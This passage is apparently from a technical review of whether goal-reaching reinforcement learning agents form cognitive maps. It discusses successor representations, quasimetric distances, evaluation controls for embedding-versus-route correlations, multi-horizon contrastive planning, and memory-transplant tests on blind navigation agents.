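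M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and counts the current state as a visit. Take a random walk on a corridor of three cells with γ = 0.5. A walker at the left end visits that cell now, which counts 1. It must then step to the middle, which counts 0.5. After two steps it is equally likely to be at either end, so each end gets 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Continuing for ever gives the first row of the table:

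```
from \ to    left   middle   right
left         1.17    0.67    0.17
middle       0.33    1.33    0.33
right        0.17    0.67    1.17
```

Each row adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying a row by 1 − γ turns it into the probabilities of finding the walker in each cell after the random delay used in contrastive training. Leaving actions out again, the best contrastive score is

f(s,g) = log [ (1 − γ)M(s,g) / p(g) ]

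so a contrastive agent learns the logarithm of the successor representation, corrected for how common each state is. The table also obeys the recursion M = I + γPM, which lets an algorithm update its predictions for one state from those for the next. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) credits Dayan with this recursion and builds a contrastive method on it.

Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman brought the successor representation into neuroscience in their 2017 paper "The hippocampus as a predictive map". They proposed that a place cell represents how soon and how often the animal can expect to visit the cell's preferred place, whereas O'Keefe and Nadel thought place cells represented locations in a Euclidean framework. In the predictive account, a place cell's activity across the environment follows one column of M. In the three-cell corridor, a place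 cell for the left end would respond at 1.17 there, 0.33 in the middle and 0.17 at the right end.

In an open room, such a column looks like a round patch, as in the classic recordings. A wall cuts the patch off, because places behind it are many steps away. If an animal always runs along a track in the same direction, the patch stretches backwards from the preferred place, because the animal can expect to reach that place soon when it is approaching but not when it has just left. Stachenfeld and colleagues argued that the theory accounts for evidence that place cells depend on reward and on the animal's behaviour as well as on position. But a match between firing patterns and columns of M does not show that the brain computes M.

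They also proposed that the *eigenvectors* of M could explain grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at many regularly spaced places. An eigenvector of P assigns a number to each state, such that replacing each state's number with the average over its possible next states multiplies every number by the same constant λ. M has the same eigenvectors, with λ replaced by 1/(1 − γλ).

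For the random walk in the seven-cell corridor, the first pattern is flat. The second is

```
A      B      C      D      E       F       G
1     0.87   0.50    0    -0.50   -0.87    -1
```

which lays the U-shaped corridor out in a line without using any coordinates. The remaining patterns rise and fall more often. With γ = 0.9 the first three have weights of 10, 4.5 and 1.8 in M, and the weight keeps shrinking as the patterns get finer. A representation with room for only a few numbers per state can therefore capture most of M by keeping the broad patterns. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggested that grid cells provide a compact set of building blocks of this kind, which can also remove noise from predictions and reveal structure at several scales. Something similar may help to explain why small embeddings contain layout, although a contrastive critic approximates the logarithm of M rather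 than M itself.

Eigenvector methods usually treat every move as reversible. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* that the resulting distances are the same in both directions, and that they measure how similar two states are under random wandering, not how many actions it takes to get from one to the other.

### Distances that depend on direction

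A trip often takes more steps in one direction than in the other. Suppose the wall cell between A and G opens, but only for an agent coming from A. The trip from A to G now takes 2 steps, while the trip from G to A still takes 6. Steccanella and colleagues use a more extreme example, a grid in which the agent can pick up a key but never drop it, so it can't return from a state with the key to a state without it.

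A *quasimetric* is a distance that allows this. It must satisfy

- d(x,x) = 0 and d(x,y) ≥ 0
- d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)

but d(x,y) need not equal d(y,x). The second condition, the triangle inequality, says that going via y can't be shorter than the best route. Embeddings can still be ordinary vectors, provided that the formula for comparing them depends on the order. A simple one takes the largest amount by which any entry of the first vector exceeds the same entry of the second, or 0 if none does. With A = (0,2) and G = (6,0), this gives 2 from A to G and 6 from G to A.

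Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that if each step carries a penalty, the lowest total penalty for getting from every state to every goal is always a quasimetric. They also proved the converse, that every quasimetric describes the lowest penalties in some environment. The quasimetric structure comes from having to reach many goals, because with a single goal the lowest penalties can be any function of the state.

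Their method, QRL, learns the costs by making the average distance between random pairs of states as large as possible, while keeping the distance across each observed step no greater than that step's cost. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. In the original corridor, six links of length 1 limit the distance from A to G to 6, and maximizing the distance makes it exactly 6.

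QRL was tested on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, using recorded data from a random policy. On a scale where 100 is the best possible, QRL scored 86 at reaching nine different states, compared with 73 for the same method with a symmetric distance. When the only goal was the hilltop, the two scored almost the same, so the variety of goals made direction important.

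The derivation of QRL assumes that an action always has the same result. If an action has random results, a lucky jump that happens once in a hundred attempts still counts as a link of length 1. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, looked for a distance that takes probabilities into account. The contrastive score is a natural candidate, but it gives states different distances to themselves. In the three-cell corridor, the best score of an end cell for itself is 0.85, while the middle cell's is 0.29. Their solution is to subtract the score of s for g from the score of g for itself. For a fixed policy this gives

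d(s,g) = log [ p(g|g) / p(g|s) ] = log [ M(g,g) / M(s,g) ]

The frequency p(g) cancels out. If the agent always takes n steps from s to g, then M(s,g) = γⁿM(g,g), and dividing d by log(1/γ) gives n. In the three-cell corridor, the distance from an end to the middle is log 2, or exactly 1 step. The distance from the middle to a given end is log 3.5, or about 1.8 steps, because the random walker goes the wrong way half the time. The distance from one end to the other is the sum of the two, log 7, or about 2.8 steps. Myers and colleagues prove that this distance is a quasimetric even when actions have random results.

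The triangle inequality also lets an agent combine separate pieces of experience. If it has travelled from A to D and, separately, from D to G, then d(A,G) can be at most d(A,D) + d(D,G), even if no recorded trip covers the whole route. In a simulated two-dimensional environment, Myers and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of trajectory and tested them on random goals, some of which required joining parts of different trajectories. An agent that used their distance reached about 80% of the goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

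But this success shows less about emergence than it may seem to, because the designers built the triangle inequality into the formula for comparing embeddings. The network would satisfy the inequality even before training, so the agent learns only which states are close.

### Whose travel time?

The ratio p(g|s,a)/p(g) measures travel time under the policy that collected the data, which may be much longer than the shortest route takes. If the wall between A and G is open but no trajectory in the data goes through it, the best contrastive scores are the same as if it were closed. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that their critic pools trips towards all goals. Its score for G at A reflects how often the agent went on to reach G, whatever goal it was pursuing, rather than how quickly it can reach G when it tries.

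In MountainCar, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the contrastive critic's values mostly resembled those of the random policy that collected the data and missed the boundaries between states that differ greatly for a skilled driver. The contrastive agent averaged 54 on the nine-state test, but its scores varied widely between runs. Requiring its distances to obey the triangle inequality raised the average to 72, well below QRL's 86.

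An agent that keeps collecting data can reduce the problem, because better critics lead to better policies, which produce more direct trips. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this process improves the policy, up to a small error, but their proof assumes a perfect critic and a filter that discards misleading trips. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance. The embedding may also keep changing as new data arrive. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that in agents with a single goal, states on failed trips become less similar to the goal.

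Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, try to recover the best routes from imperfect data. They start with the contrastive distance and add two requirements to the triangle inequality. The first is that choosing an action costs nothing, so that d(s,(s,a)) = 0. By the triangle inequality, d(s,g) can then be no greater than the distance that remains after any action, including the best one. The second is

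exp[−d((s,a),g)] = γ × average of exp[−d(s′,g)]

where the average is over the next states s′ that the action may lead to. This makes a lucky jump count only in proportion to its probability. They prove that applying these requirements repeatedly produces the optimal distances, as long as the data include every action in every state.

Real data rarely do, and the practical results are mixed. On a large maze for a simulated humanoid, where the training data consist of short trips that the agent must combine, the method succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 9% for their 2024 approach and 4% for plain contrastive learning. In a maze with random teleporters, it succeeded 29% of the time, far above QRL and contrastive learning, but a method without a quasimetric reached 44%.

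Steccanella and colleagues avoid the dependence on behaviour differently, by defining distance as the smallest number of actions that could lead from one state to another, whatever the probability. If an agent gets from one state to another in n steps, the distance between them is at most n, even if its policy was poor. But this definition brings back the problem of lucky jumps, because going through a door that opens once in a thousand attempts counts as a single step.

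Experience also affects how well organised an embedding is. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a maze shaped like a branching tree with 127 nodes. The agent learns to predict which node comes next and whether it will find a reward there, but it is not goal-conditioned. In exploratory mode, it favours actions whose results it expects to be informative. At each exploratory step, it has a probability p of switching to reward-driven mode, in which it follows its current estimates until it reaches the reward. It then explores for at least seven steps. Shilova and colleagues varied only p and trained 30 agents for each value.

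They measured three properties of the internal vectors directly, without relying on UMAP plots:

- whether the vectors along a path towards or away from the root follow the order of depth in the maze (a rank correlation)
- whether the nearest neighbours of a vector represent movement in the same direction, inward or outward
- how much longer the path through the vectors is than a straight line between its ends

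Agents that explored more did better on all three and predicted transitions more accurately. But agents with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 found the reward fastest, because they explored enough to learn where it was and then went back for it. So the agents with the best-organised representations did not perform best.

The experimenters set p themselves and kept the network and training method the same, so the result is good evidence that behaviour shaped the representation. Shilova and colleagues trained the same model on the recorded paths of real mice, and the paths of mice that spread their visits more widely gave better-organised vectors. This evidence is weaker because nobody controlled how much the mice explored, and the study did not compare the vectors with brain recordings.

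None of the three measures fully tests connectivity. An embedding could get the order of depth right on every path and still put two dead ends at the same depth in the same place, even though they are in opposite halves of the tree and 12 steps apart.

### What Euclidean space cannot hold

Even with perfect data, the formula for comparing embeddings limits which maps they can represent exactly. Ordinary straight-line distance already fails for the ring of four rooms, where Q and S would have to share a point, and adding dimensions doesn't help. For any four points P, Q, R and S in Euclidean space,

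PR² + QS² ≤ PQ² + QR² + RS² + SP²

If neighbouring rooms are 1 apart, the right-hand side is 4, but putting both opposite pairs 2 apart would make the left-hand side 8. The best compromise with neighbours exactly 1 apart is a square, where opposite rooms are about 1.41 apart instead of 2.

The square still places neighbouring rooms closer together than opposite rooms, so a rank correlation would be perfect. Its squared distances, 1 and 2, are even exact. An embedding may therefore contain the connections despite a poor fit to straight-line distance.

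The formula that handled the one-way door can represent the ring exactly. Give each room a list of its shortest distances to P, Q, R and S:

```
P = (0,1,2,1)
Q = (1,0,1,2)
R = (2,1,0,1)
S = (1,2,1,0)
```

The most by which any entry in one list exceeds the matching entry in another is then 1 for neighbouring rooms and 2 for opposite ones. The same method works for any environment in which every state is reachable from every other, with or without one-way doors, but it needs one number for each state. A network that has to describe thousands of positions with 64 numbers may have to get some distances wrong, and the loss and the data determine which ones.

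## Do distances in the embedding match the distances travelled?

In a simulated maze, researchers know where the walls are, so they can compute the true length of every route and compare it with the distances in an agent's embedding. The basic test has four steps:

1. Divide the maze into cells and draw its state graph.
2. Sample pairs of states and find each pair's graph distance with a shortest-path algorithm.
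3. Pass the same states through the trained network and compute the distances between their embeddings.
4. Compare the two lists of distances.

The result is a number, which is easier to compare between agents than the paired heat maps of embedding distance and true step counts in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026).

Researchers also have to choose which embeddings to compare. A contrastive loss does not directly constrain the distance between two goal embeddings, so that distance may match distances in the maze poorly even if the critic scores every route correctly. The fairest test uses the same comparison as the agent's critic.

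### Three measures of agreement

Rank correlation asks whether the two lists put the pairs in the same order. Replace each distance by its rank, from the shortest to the longest, and give tied distances the average of the ranks they occupy. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two ranks of pair i and m is the mean rank, then

ρ = Σ (aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − m)² × Σ (bᵢ − m)² ]

The result is 1 if the orders agree completely, 0 if there is no overall trend and −1 if one order reverses the other. Stretching the long distances does not change the result as long as the order stays the same.

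Alongside correlations, Steccanella and colleagues use a stricter measure, the ratio coefficient of variation. They divide each embedding distance by the graph distance, then divide the standard deviation of these ratios by their mean. An embedding in which every distance is 1.5 times too long scores 0, the best possible score, but one that shortens only the long routes scores above 0. For example, when a square represents the ring of four rooms, the rank correlation is 1, but the ratio is 1 for neighbouring rooms and 0.71 for opposite ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.15.

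Edge recovery tests only the direct connections. It treats two states as joined if their embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold. *Precision* is the share of proposed edges that exist, and *recall* is the share of real edges that the method proposes. An embedding can do well on this measure and badly on the others. For example, the hand-made vectors that fitted G4RL's loss exactly in the U-shaped corridor recover its edges perfectly if the threshold applies to their inner products instead of their distances. But the rank correlation between their distances and the graph distances is only 0.44.

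### A high score without a map

Suppose a network does nothing but copy its input coordinates. Its embedding distances in the corridor are then straight-line distances, which contain no information about the wall. The seven cells form 21 pairs:

```
steps by route   pairs   straight-line distance
1                6       1
2                5       1.41 (BD, DF) or 2 (AC, CE, EG)
3                4       2.24
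4                3       2 (BF) or 2.83 (AE, CG)
5                2       2.24
6                1       2 (AG)
```

The rank correlation is 0.84, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a map. It is high because 15 of the 21 pairs are no more than three steps apart, and among those pairs a longer route always means a longer straight-line distance. The coordinates also recover every edge, since the six closest pairs are the six real links. Only the ratio coefficient of variation, at 0.27, indicates a problem, and it is hard to tell whether 0.27 is bad without a baseline.

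The nine pairs with one cell in each arm give a different result. Each entry below is the number of steps, followed by the straight-line distance:

```
        E           F           G
A    4 (2.83)    5 (2.24)    6 (2.00)
B    3 (2.24)    4 (2.00)    5 (2.24)
C    2 (2.00)    3 (2.24)    4 (2.83)
```

The shortest route, from C to E, and the longest, from A to G, connect points the same straight-line distance apart. Over these nine pairs, the rank correlation is exactly 0.

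The best possible contrastive scores for a random walker in this corridor, with γ = 0.9, can also be ranked by treating a lower score as a greater distance. Their rank correlation with graph distance is 0.95 over all 21 pairs and 0.99 over the nine pairs across the wall. These scores follow the route, and their correlation is higher than that of plain coordinates by only 0.11 over all pairs but by 0.99 across the wall.

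A convincing test therefore needs several things besides a correlation:

- **Wall-separated pairs.** These are the pairs for which route and straight line disagree, and the test should report them separately.
- **A straight-line baseline.** The correlation between straight-line distance and graph distance, over the same pairs, is the score that an embedding has to beat.
- **An untrained control.** This matters most when the input contains coordinates.
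- **Held-out states.** If training fitted the distances between particular states, the network may have memorised them. States or pairs of states that it never trained on show whether the layout extends further.

Edge recovery is informative only if some walls are thinner than a step. Suppose a thin wall separates two columns of three cells, with an opening only at the bottom. The cells have five real links, but seven pairs of cells lie one unit apart. Linking every pair whose coordinates are one unit apart would then give a recall of 100% and a precision of 71%.

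### What happens when studies add these controls

In *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, Manir and Oates (2025) trained a graph network to mark which cells of a 10 × 10 grid lie on the shortest path between two corners. Distances between the network's internal vectors had a rank correlation of 0.91 with distances in the grid, and they concluded that the network had built "an internal mental map". But the input for each cell included its coordinates, and the grid had no walls. When they replaced the inputs with random noise and kept the graph's connections, the correlation fell to about zero, so it depended on the coordinates. The network also learned from labelled examples and was not a goal-reaching agent.

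It helps to compare an embedding with both graph distance and straight-line distance. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a U-shaped maze, its agent's embedding had a correlation of 0.756 with graph distance, against 0.471 for a standard contrastive agent. But its correlation with straight-line distance was also higher, at 0.690 against 0.456.

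A partial rank correlation estimates how much agreement with the route remains after removing what straight-line distance can explain. If e, g and s stand for embedding, graph and straight-line distance, it is

(ρ_eg − ρ_es ρ_gs) / √[ (1 − ρ_es²)(1 − ρ_gs²) ]

For the ideal contrastive scores in the corridor, this partial correlation is 0.88. But a partial correlation cannot show where the structure came from. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trains embedding distances to match the time the agent takes to reach each goal, so a high value for its agent would not show that the structure arises without such a target.

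*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of this kind for contrastive agents. It compares ordinary critics, which score a goal by the straight-line distance between embeddings, with critics that measure distance in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space is curved. It resembles ordinary space at short range, but long distances in it behave like distances along the branches of a tree. The agent was a simulated four-legged robot in a large U-shaped maze.

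Across 20,000 pairs of states and goals, the hyperbolic critics had a higher rank correlation with route length than the ordinary critics. Because a critic could also score well by tracking straight-line distance, Klein and colleagues selected pairs of goals at similar straight-line distances whose routes differed in length by at least 10 units. They then checked whether the critic placed the goal with the longer route further away. Guessing orders 50% of these pairs correctly, and straight-line distance does about as well. The hyperbolic critics ordered the goals correctly more often than the ordinary ones did.

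They also looked at states where the goal is close by but behind a wall. Holding the action fixed, they computed the direction in which a small change in the robot's position would raise the critic's score the most. This direction tended to point at the wall for the ordinary critics, but not for the hyperbolic ones.

Even with 16 layers, the trained ordinary critics gave high scores to positions across the wall from the goal. They did so although the best contrastive scores follow the route, and ordinary space can represent a corridor accurately by unrolling it into a line. A proof about the ideal scores therefore cannot replace a measurement of the trained network. Klein and colleagues think that ordinary networks can learn to unroll a maze but may need to be very deep, whereas hyperbolic space makes the right shape easier to learn.

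Their performance results fit this explanation. They trained agents only on starts and goals at most three units apart, then tested them on goals on the far side of a smaller U-shaped maze. The hyperbolic agents stayed at these goals longer at every network depth. Making the space nearly flat removed their advantage in two mazes, but in an arena without walls the flattest space worked best. However, the designers built part of the geometry into this method, and testing an untrained hyperbolic critic would show how much.

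### Embeddings for many time horizons

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan From Random Exploration*, asked whether random wandering is enough to learn a map. As in Tolman and Honzik's set-up, exploration comes first and goals come later. A simulated point wanders through a maze on a grid. At each step it picks one of eight neighbouring positions or stays put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The main models learned from 4 million such steps in each of two mazes, Large and Giant.

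Contrastive reinforcement learning mixes short and long delays in one embedding. Kong and colleagues instead give the network a number of steps τ, the *horizon*, as an extra input, so the same position has a different embedding at each horizon. One encoder turns the current state x into h(x,τ), another turns a possible future state y into g(y,τ), and both vectors have length 1. The score is

G(x,y,τ) = β₀(τ) h(x,τ)·g(y,τ) + β₁(τ)

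where the network also learns β₀ and β₁. Training is contrastive, with states from exactly τ steps later as the positive examples, and it uses no actions, rewards or distances. The best possible score is again a log ratio:

G*(x,y,τ) = log [ p(y|x,τ) / p(y) ]

Two propositions describe what this ideal score contains.

The first says that short horizons encode route length. If the walker's steps become ever smaller and more frequent, its movement approaches a continuous diffusion, like heat spreading through a room with insulating walls. In this limit, as the horizon shrinks to zero,

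−4ατ G*(x,y,τ) → d(x,y)²

where d is the length of the shortest route and α measures how fast the walker spreads. The probability of covering a distance d in a very short time falls roughly as exp(−d²/4ατ), and heat has to go round a wall. A point just behind a wall therefore scores lower than one that is further away in a straight line but has a shorter route.

The second proposition says that long horizons encode which regions connect. For a random walk on a finite grid,

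G*(x,y,τ) = log [ 1 + Σⱼ λⱼ^τ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(y) ]

The ψⱼ are the eigenvectors of the walk, the same kind of patterns that appear in the successor representation, and the sum leaves out the flat one. Each λ in the sum has an absolute value below 1, so its pattern fades as the power τ grows, and patterns with λ near 1 last longest. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, the longest-lasting pattern takes different values in each room, because a walker's position stops depending on its starting corner long before it stops depending on its starting room. As τ increases further, all the scores approach 0.

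The corridor shows the trade-off. Suppose a walker at A stays, tries to move back or tries to move forward with equal probability at each step. The ratio p(y|x,τ)/p(y) is then

```
future cell     A      B      C      D      E      F      G
1 step         4.67   2.33   0      0      0      0      0
16 steps       1.65   1.52   1.27   0.98   0.71   0.49   0.38
64 steps       1.02   1.02   1.01   1.00   0.99   0.98   0.98
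```

At a horizon of 1, the ratios differ sharply between near cells but are the same for C and G. At 16 they fall steadily along the whole route, and at 64 they have nearly levelled out. The top row also shows a limit of the first proposition. A continuous diffusion has some chance of being anywhere after any length of time, but a walker on a grid can't travel more cells than it has taken steps.

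To test the trained embeddings, Kong and colleagues computed the rank correlation between embedding distance and route length in the Large maze. They separated near pairs, at most eight steps apart, from far pairs:

```
horizon          1      16     256    4096
near pairs      0.95   0.91   0.58   0.57
far pairs      -0.01   0.88   0.97   0.70
```

The pattern fits the theory well. At a horizon of 1, the embedding orders near pairs almost perfectly but contains no useful information about far ones. At 256, it orders far pairs almost perfectly but no longer separates near pairs clearly. By 4096, the correlation for far pairs has fallen too, as one would expect if the walker's position depends less on where it started.

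Splitting the pairs by distance makes this test more informative than a single correlation. The input is also the same at all four horizons, so coordinates alone cannot explain why the correlation for far pairs rises from −0.01 to 0.97. But the table has no straight-line baseline, and an embedding could follow straight-line distance over a different range at each horizon. This especially weakens the near-pair correlation of 0.95 as evidence, because route and straight-line distances usually agree for near pairs, as they do for every pair up to three steps apart in the corridor. Far pairs separated by walls would provide a decisive test. The table also compares embeddings only with route length, so it tests the claim about connected regions indirectly.

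### Planning with the scores

Kong and colleagues did not train a policy to reach goals. They wrote a planning rule that uses the learned scores together with a second network, which predicts the result of a single action. For each possible action, the planner predicts the next state x′ and computes its progress towards the goal y at every horizon:

Δ(τ) = exp G(x′,y,τ) − exp G(x,y,τ)

The agent takes the best action, observes where it ends up and starts again. Because it predicts only one step ahead, its errors do not build up over a long imagined route.

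In the corridor, an agent at A with G as its goal should move to B. With the ideal scores, this move makes no progress at a horizon of 1, progress of 0.11 at 16 and 0.005 at 64. The useful horizon depends on the distance to the goal. Kong and colleagues show that, in open space, the best horizon for a small step grows with the square of that distance.

They tried two ways of combining horizons. *Greedy planning* picks the action with the largest progress at any single horizon. *Potential-ascent planning* averages the progress over all horizons. Greedy planning can get stuck going back and forth. Suppose exp G at two horizons is 0.2 and 0.8 in one state, and 0.8 and 0.2 in another. Moving either way raises one of the values by 0.6, so a greedy planner may keep switching between the two states forever. Averaging prevents such loops if the predictions are exact and every step raises the average,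 because the agent then can't return to an earlier state. But the agent may still reach a state where no move raises the average.

With positions as input, the shares of goals reached on the benchmark's five standard tasks, averaged over three training runs, were:

```
                               Large    Giant
greedy planning                0.92     0.76
potential-ascent planning      0.75     0.79
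HILP                           0.49     0.00
QRL                            0.33     0.02
```

HILP is an earlier method that learns an embedding in which straight-line distance approximates the number of steps, and QRL is Wang and colleagues' quasimetric method. Both also learned from random data. On random pairs of distant starts and goals, greedy planning reached 97% of the goals in Large and 85% in Giant. It reached 95% and 78% with overhead images instead of coordinates, so the method does not need the agent's position as numbers.

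The comparison with other methods is not entirely even. HILP and QRL had 1 million transitions from random actions, while the planners' scores came from 4 million steps on a grid, each lasting five simulator steps. Greedy planning still reached 0.91 in Large and 0.49 in Giant with a walk of 1 million steps, so the number of transitions cannot fully explain the difference. The grid moves may also have covered the mazes better than random actions did.

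Greedy planning reached more goals when the walker could explore more of the Large maze. It reached 9% of the goals when the walker could explore a quarter of the maze, 24% with half, 56% with three quarters and 92% with all of it. This is close to a test on held-out states, and it suggests that the embedding does not extend reliably to places the walker never visited. Each network also learned in only one environment.

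First-person views were harder. In a simulated apartment, a planner that used both images and position reached 71% of the goals on a grid, while random moves reached 38%. A planner that used only position kept turning on the spot and reached none.

Of the four claims about cognitive maps, this study best supports the one about learning. The network received no distances, routes or goals, yet at the right horizon its embeddings put distant places in nearly the right order. The agent can also use these embeddings for goals that nobody had chosen during exploration. But its designers wrote the rule it uses to act on them, and chose to give the network a range of horizons. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary goal-conditioned policy would develop such a map or use it. Both networks stay fixed while the agent plans, so if a door closed, the scores would still lead the agent towards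 it.

### Does a closer match go with more success?

*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) measured both on the same agents. The agents learn by copying the actions in recorded trips, a method called behavioural cloning. The trips were at most four maze cells long and the test goals were further away, so the agents had to combine pieces of different trips. Each agent's policy receives embeddings of the current state and the goal, which an additional loss shapes during training.

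The study's own method, BYOL-γ, trains a predictor to predict the embedding of the state k steps later from the current embedding and action. It draws k at random in the same way as contrastive reinforcement learning but uses no negative examples. Lawson and colleagues prove that the method approximates the successor representation when the network is linear, starting states are uniformly distributed, and moves are equally likely in both directions.

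They compared it with three other losses: plain BYOL, which predicts only the next state; TRA, which is contrastive; and TD-SR, which learns the successor representation through its recursion. For each, they computed the correlation between similarity in the embedding and shortest-path distance over 10,000 pairs, and averaged the results over four training runs and four mazes:

```
method     correlation with shortest path    success in mazes
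BYOL-γ     0.66                              39%
TD-SR      0.53                              36%
TRA        0.32                              31%
BYOL       0.27                              26%
```

The order is the same in both columns. Lawson and colleagues suggest that TRA does worse because of its negative examples. If one trip in the corridor goes from A to D and another from D to G, G is never a positive example for A but may often be a negative one, which pushes their embeddings apart. BYOL-γ uses no negative examples, and the two trips can still link A to G through D.

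However, with only four methods, the rankings by correlation and by success would match one time in 24 even if the two were unrelated. The table has no straight-line baseline or untrained control, so the higher correlations may partly reflect better information about position. The top two methods are also the only ones that received the action as an input during training, although removing it from BYOL-γ left average success unchanged. Cause and effect are uncertain too, because learning to copy actions also changes the embeddings. Shilova and colleagues also found that the agents with the best-organised representations were not the fastest to find the reward.

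Steccanella and colleagues tested several learned distances separately from the policy by giving each one to the same simple planner. The planner tries random sequences of actions in the true simulator and picks the one that ends closest to the goal, as measured by the learned distance. Only the distance differed, so differences in success should come from it.

Their main method, MadDist, learns from recorded trajectories. For two states that the agent visited at times i and j, the main part of its loss is

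[ d(sᵢ,sⱼ) / (j − i) − 1 ]²

which pulls the learned distance d towards the number of steps taken. Dividing by j − i stops long trips from dominating the loss. Two further terms push random pairs of states apart and penalise any distance greater than the number of steps actually observed. The formula for comparing embeddings is a quasimetric.

MadDist gave more accurate distances than the earlier methods in every environment where Steccanella and colleagues compared them, but some of these environments test the claim about maps better than others. In one grid with noisy observations, the true distance is the difference in rows plus the difference in columns, so a network can do well by reading the coordinates and ignoring the noise. A grid with a cliff is a harder test because stepping off the edge returns the agent to the start. This makes some trips much shorter than the trips back, which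 the coordinates alone don't reveal.

MadDist also had the highest success rate with the shared planner in most of the mazes. In a maze with a four-legged robot and data from a random policy, it reached 80% of the goals, compared with 49% for QRL and 1% for an embedding with ordinary straight-line distance. As with ChronoSRL, step counts are part of the training target, so this is evidence that accurate distances help a planner, not that they emerge from learning to reach goals.

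The quasimetric formula alone does not explain the advantage. Steccanella and colleagues also used it in an older method that lacks the push between random pairs. In the large point maze, that version reached 99% of the goals when the data contained complete trips, but only 17% when the data contained short trips that it had to combine. MadDist reached 100% in both cases.

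## Can a map be decoded from the memory of an agent trained only to reach goals?

An agent trained in a single maze can store the layout in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an unfamiliar building, it has to learn the layout as it goes, so any map of that building must be in its memory, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. Researchers look for such a map by training a decoder to draw the layout from the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues did this with agents that could not see.

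### Finding the way without sight

The agent is a simulated cylinder in a digital copy of a real house. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. At each step it receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It also receives a signal when the goal is within half a metre. It has no camera or touch sensor. The policy is an LSTM, a common type of neural network with memory. The memory consists of 3,072 numbers, is reset before every trip, and has no built-in spatial structure.

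Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings. The reward at each step was the reduction in graph distance to the goal minus a small time penalty, with a bonus for stopping at the goal. The simulator computed the graph distance, so the reward contained information about routes. But the agents received no reward during testing, which took place in 18 new buildings, so they could not have learned those layouts from the reward signal.

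The agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1% of test trips. Their path efficiency, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's path, averaged 62.9% over all trips, with failed trips counted as 0. An agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often (94.0%) but had an efficiency of 83.0%.

Following walls explains only part of the blind agents' success. Wijmans and colleagues compared the agents with a "bug algorithm", which heads straight for the goal and follows the wall whenever it hits one. Even when they gave the algorithm the better direction to turn at each wall, its efficiency was only 46%.

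Agents that could use only the current step almost never reached the goal. Performance improved with longer memory until agents could use about the last 1,000 steps, in which they travelled 89 m on average. The exact number of steps is uncertain because these agents had trained with unlimited memory. In a separate experiment, agents trained with a 256-step memory still did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

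The memory also contained information that no sensor supplied directly. A linear decoder could detect from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The agent can infer a collision because its position hardly changes when it tries to walk through a wall. Neither a long memory nor a record of collisions is a map, however. An agent would also need a long memory to remember which way it had already tried to go round an obstacle.

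### Giving one agent's memory to another

In 1973 the psychologist Emil Menzel had someone carry a chimpanzee around and show it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues designed a similar test for their agents:

1. The first agent walks from a start to a target in a new house.
2. A second agent with the same design begins at the start, with the first agent's final memory in place of an empty one.
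3. The second agent walks to the target. In another version, it begins at the target and walks back to the start.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent, which has its own weights, on this task. This training did not change the first agent, so the first agent was never rewarded for storing anything for a successor.

With the transplanted memory, the second agent had a path efficiency of 85.0%, slightly above that of the agent with a depth camera. It rarely followed walls and did equally well in both directions.

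In one control, the second agent began with an empty memory. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the first agent's path. The two controls performed about equally, and the second agent did better with the trained memory than in either control, by 13 percentage points in efficiency and 4 in success. These differences are a fairer estimate of how much the memory helped than the 22-point gap between the two agents, because the second agent's tests left out the trips on which the first had failed. The untrained control also shows that the agent had to learn what to store, since a random network's memory of the same path helped about as little as an empty memory.

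Most of the gain seems to come from cutting out detours. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 trips and found at least one in 62% of the trips. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m. They also measured how far the first agent's path strayed from the second's, and subtracted how far the second's strayed from the first's. A large difference means the second agent skipped detours. On the outward trip, the difference was 0.52 with the trained memory and 0.21 to 0.23 with the controls. The results for the return trip were similar.

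They also argue that the memory supports inferences about places the first agent never visited, such as the open floor between two walls it had followed. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path on the way out and 0.55 m on the way back. These distances are only one or two forward steps. A second agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path, so the figures need to be compared with that agent's before they count as evidence of inference.

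A simpler explanation is that the memory contains a route with the loops removed, which the second agent can follow in either direction. Both versions of the test use the same two endpoints, so they cannot distinguish such a route from a map. Sending the second agent to a third place, such as a room the first agent had entered by mistake, could distinguish the two.

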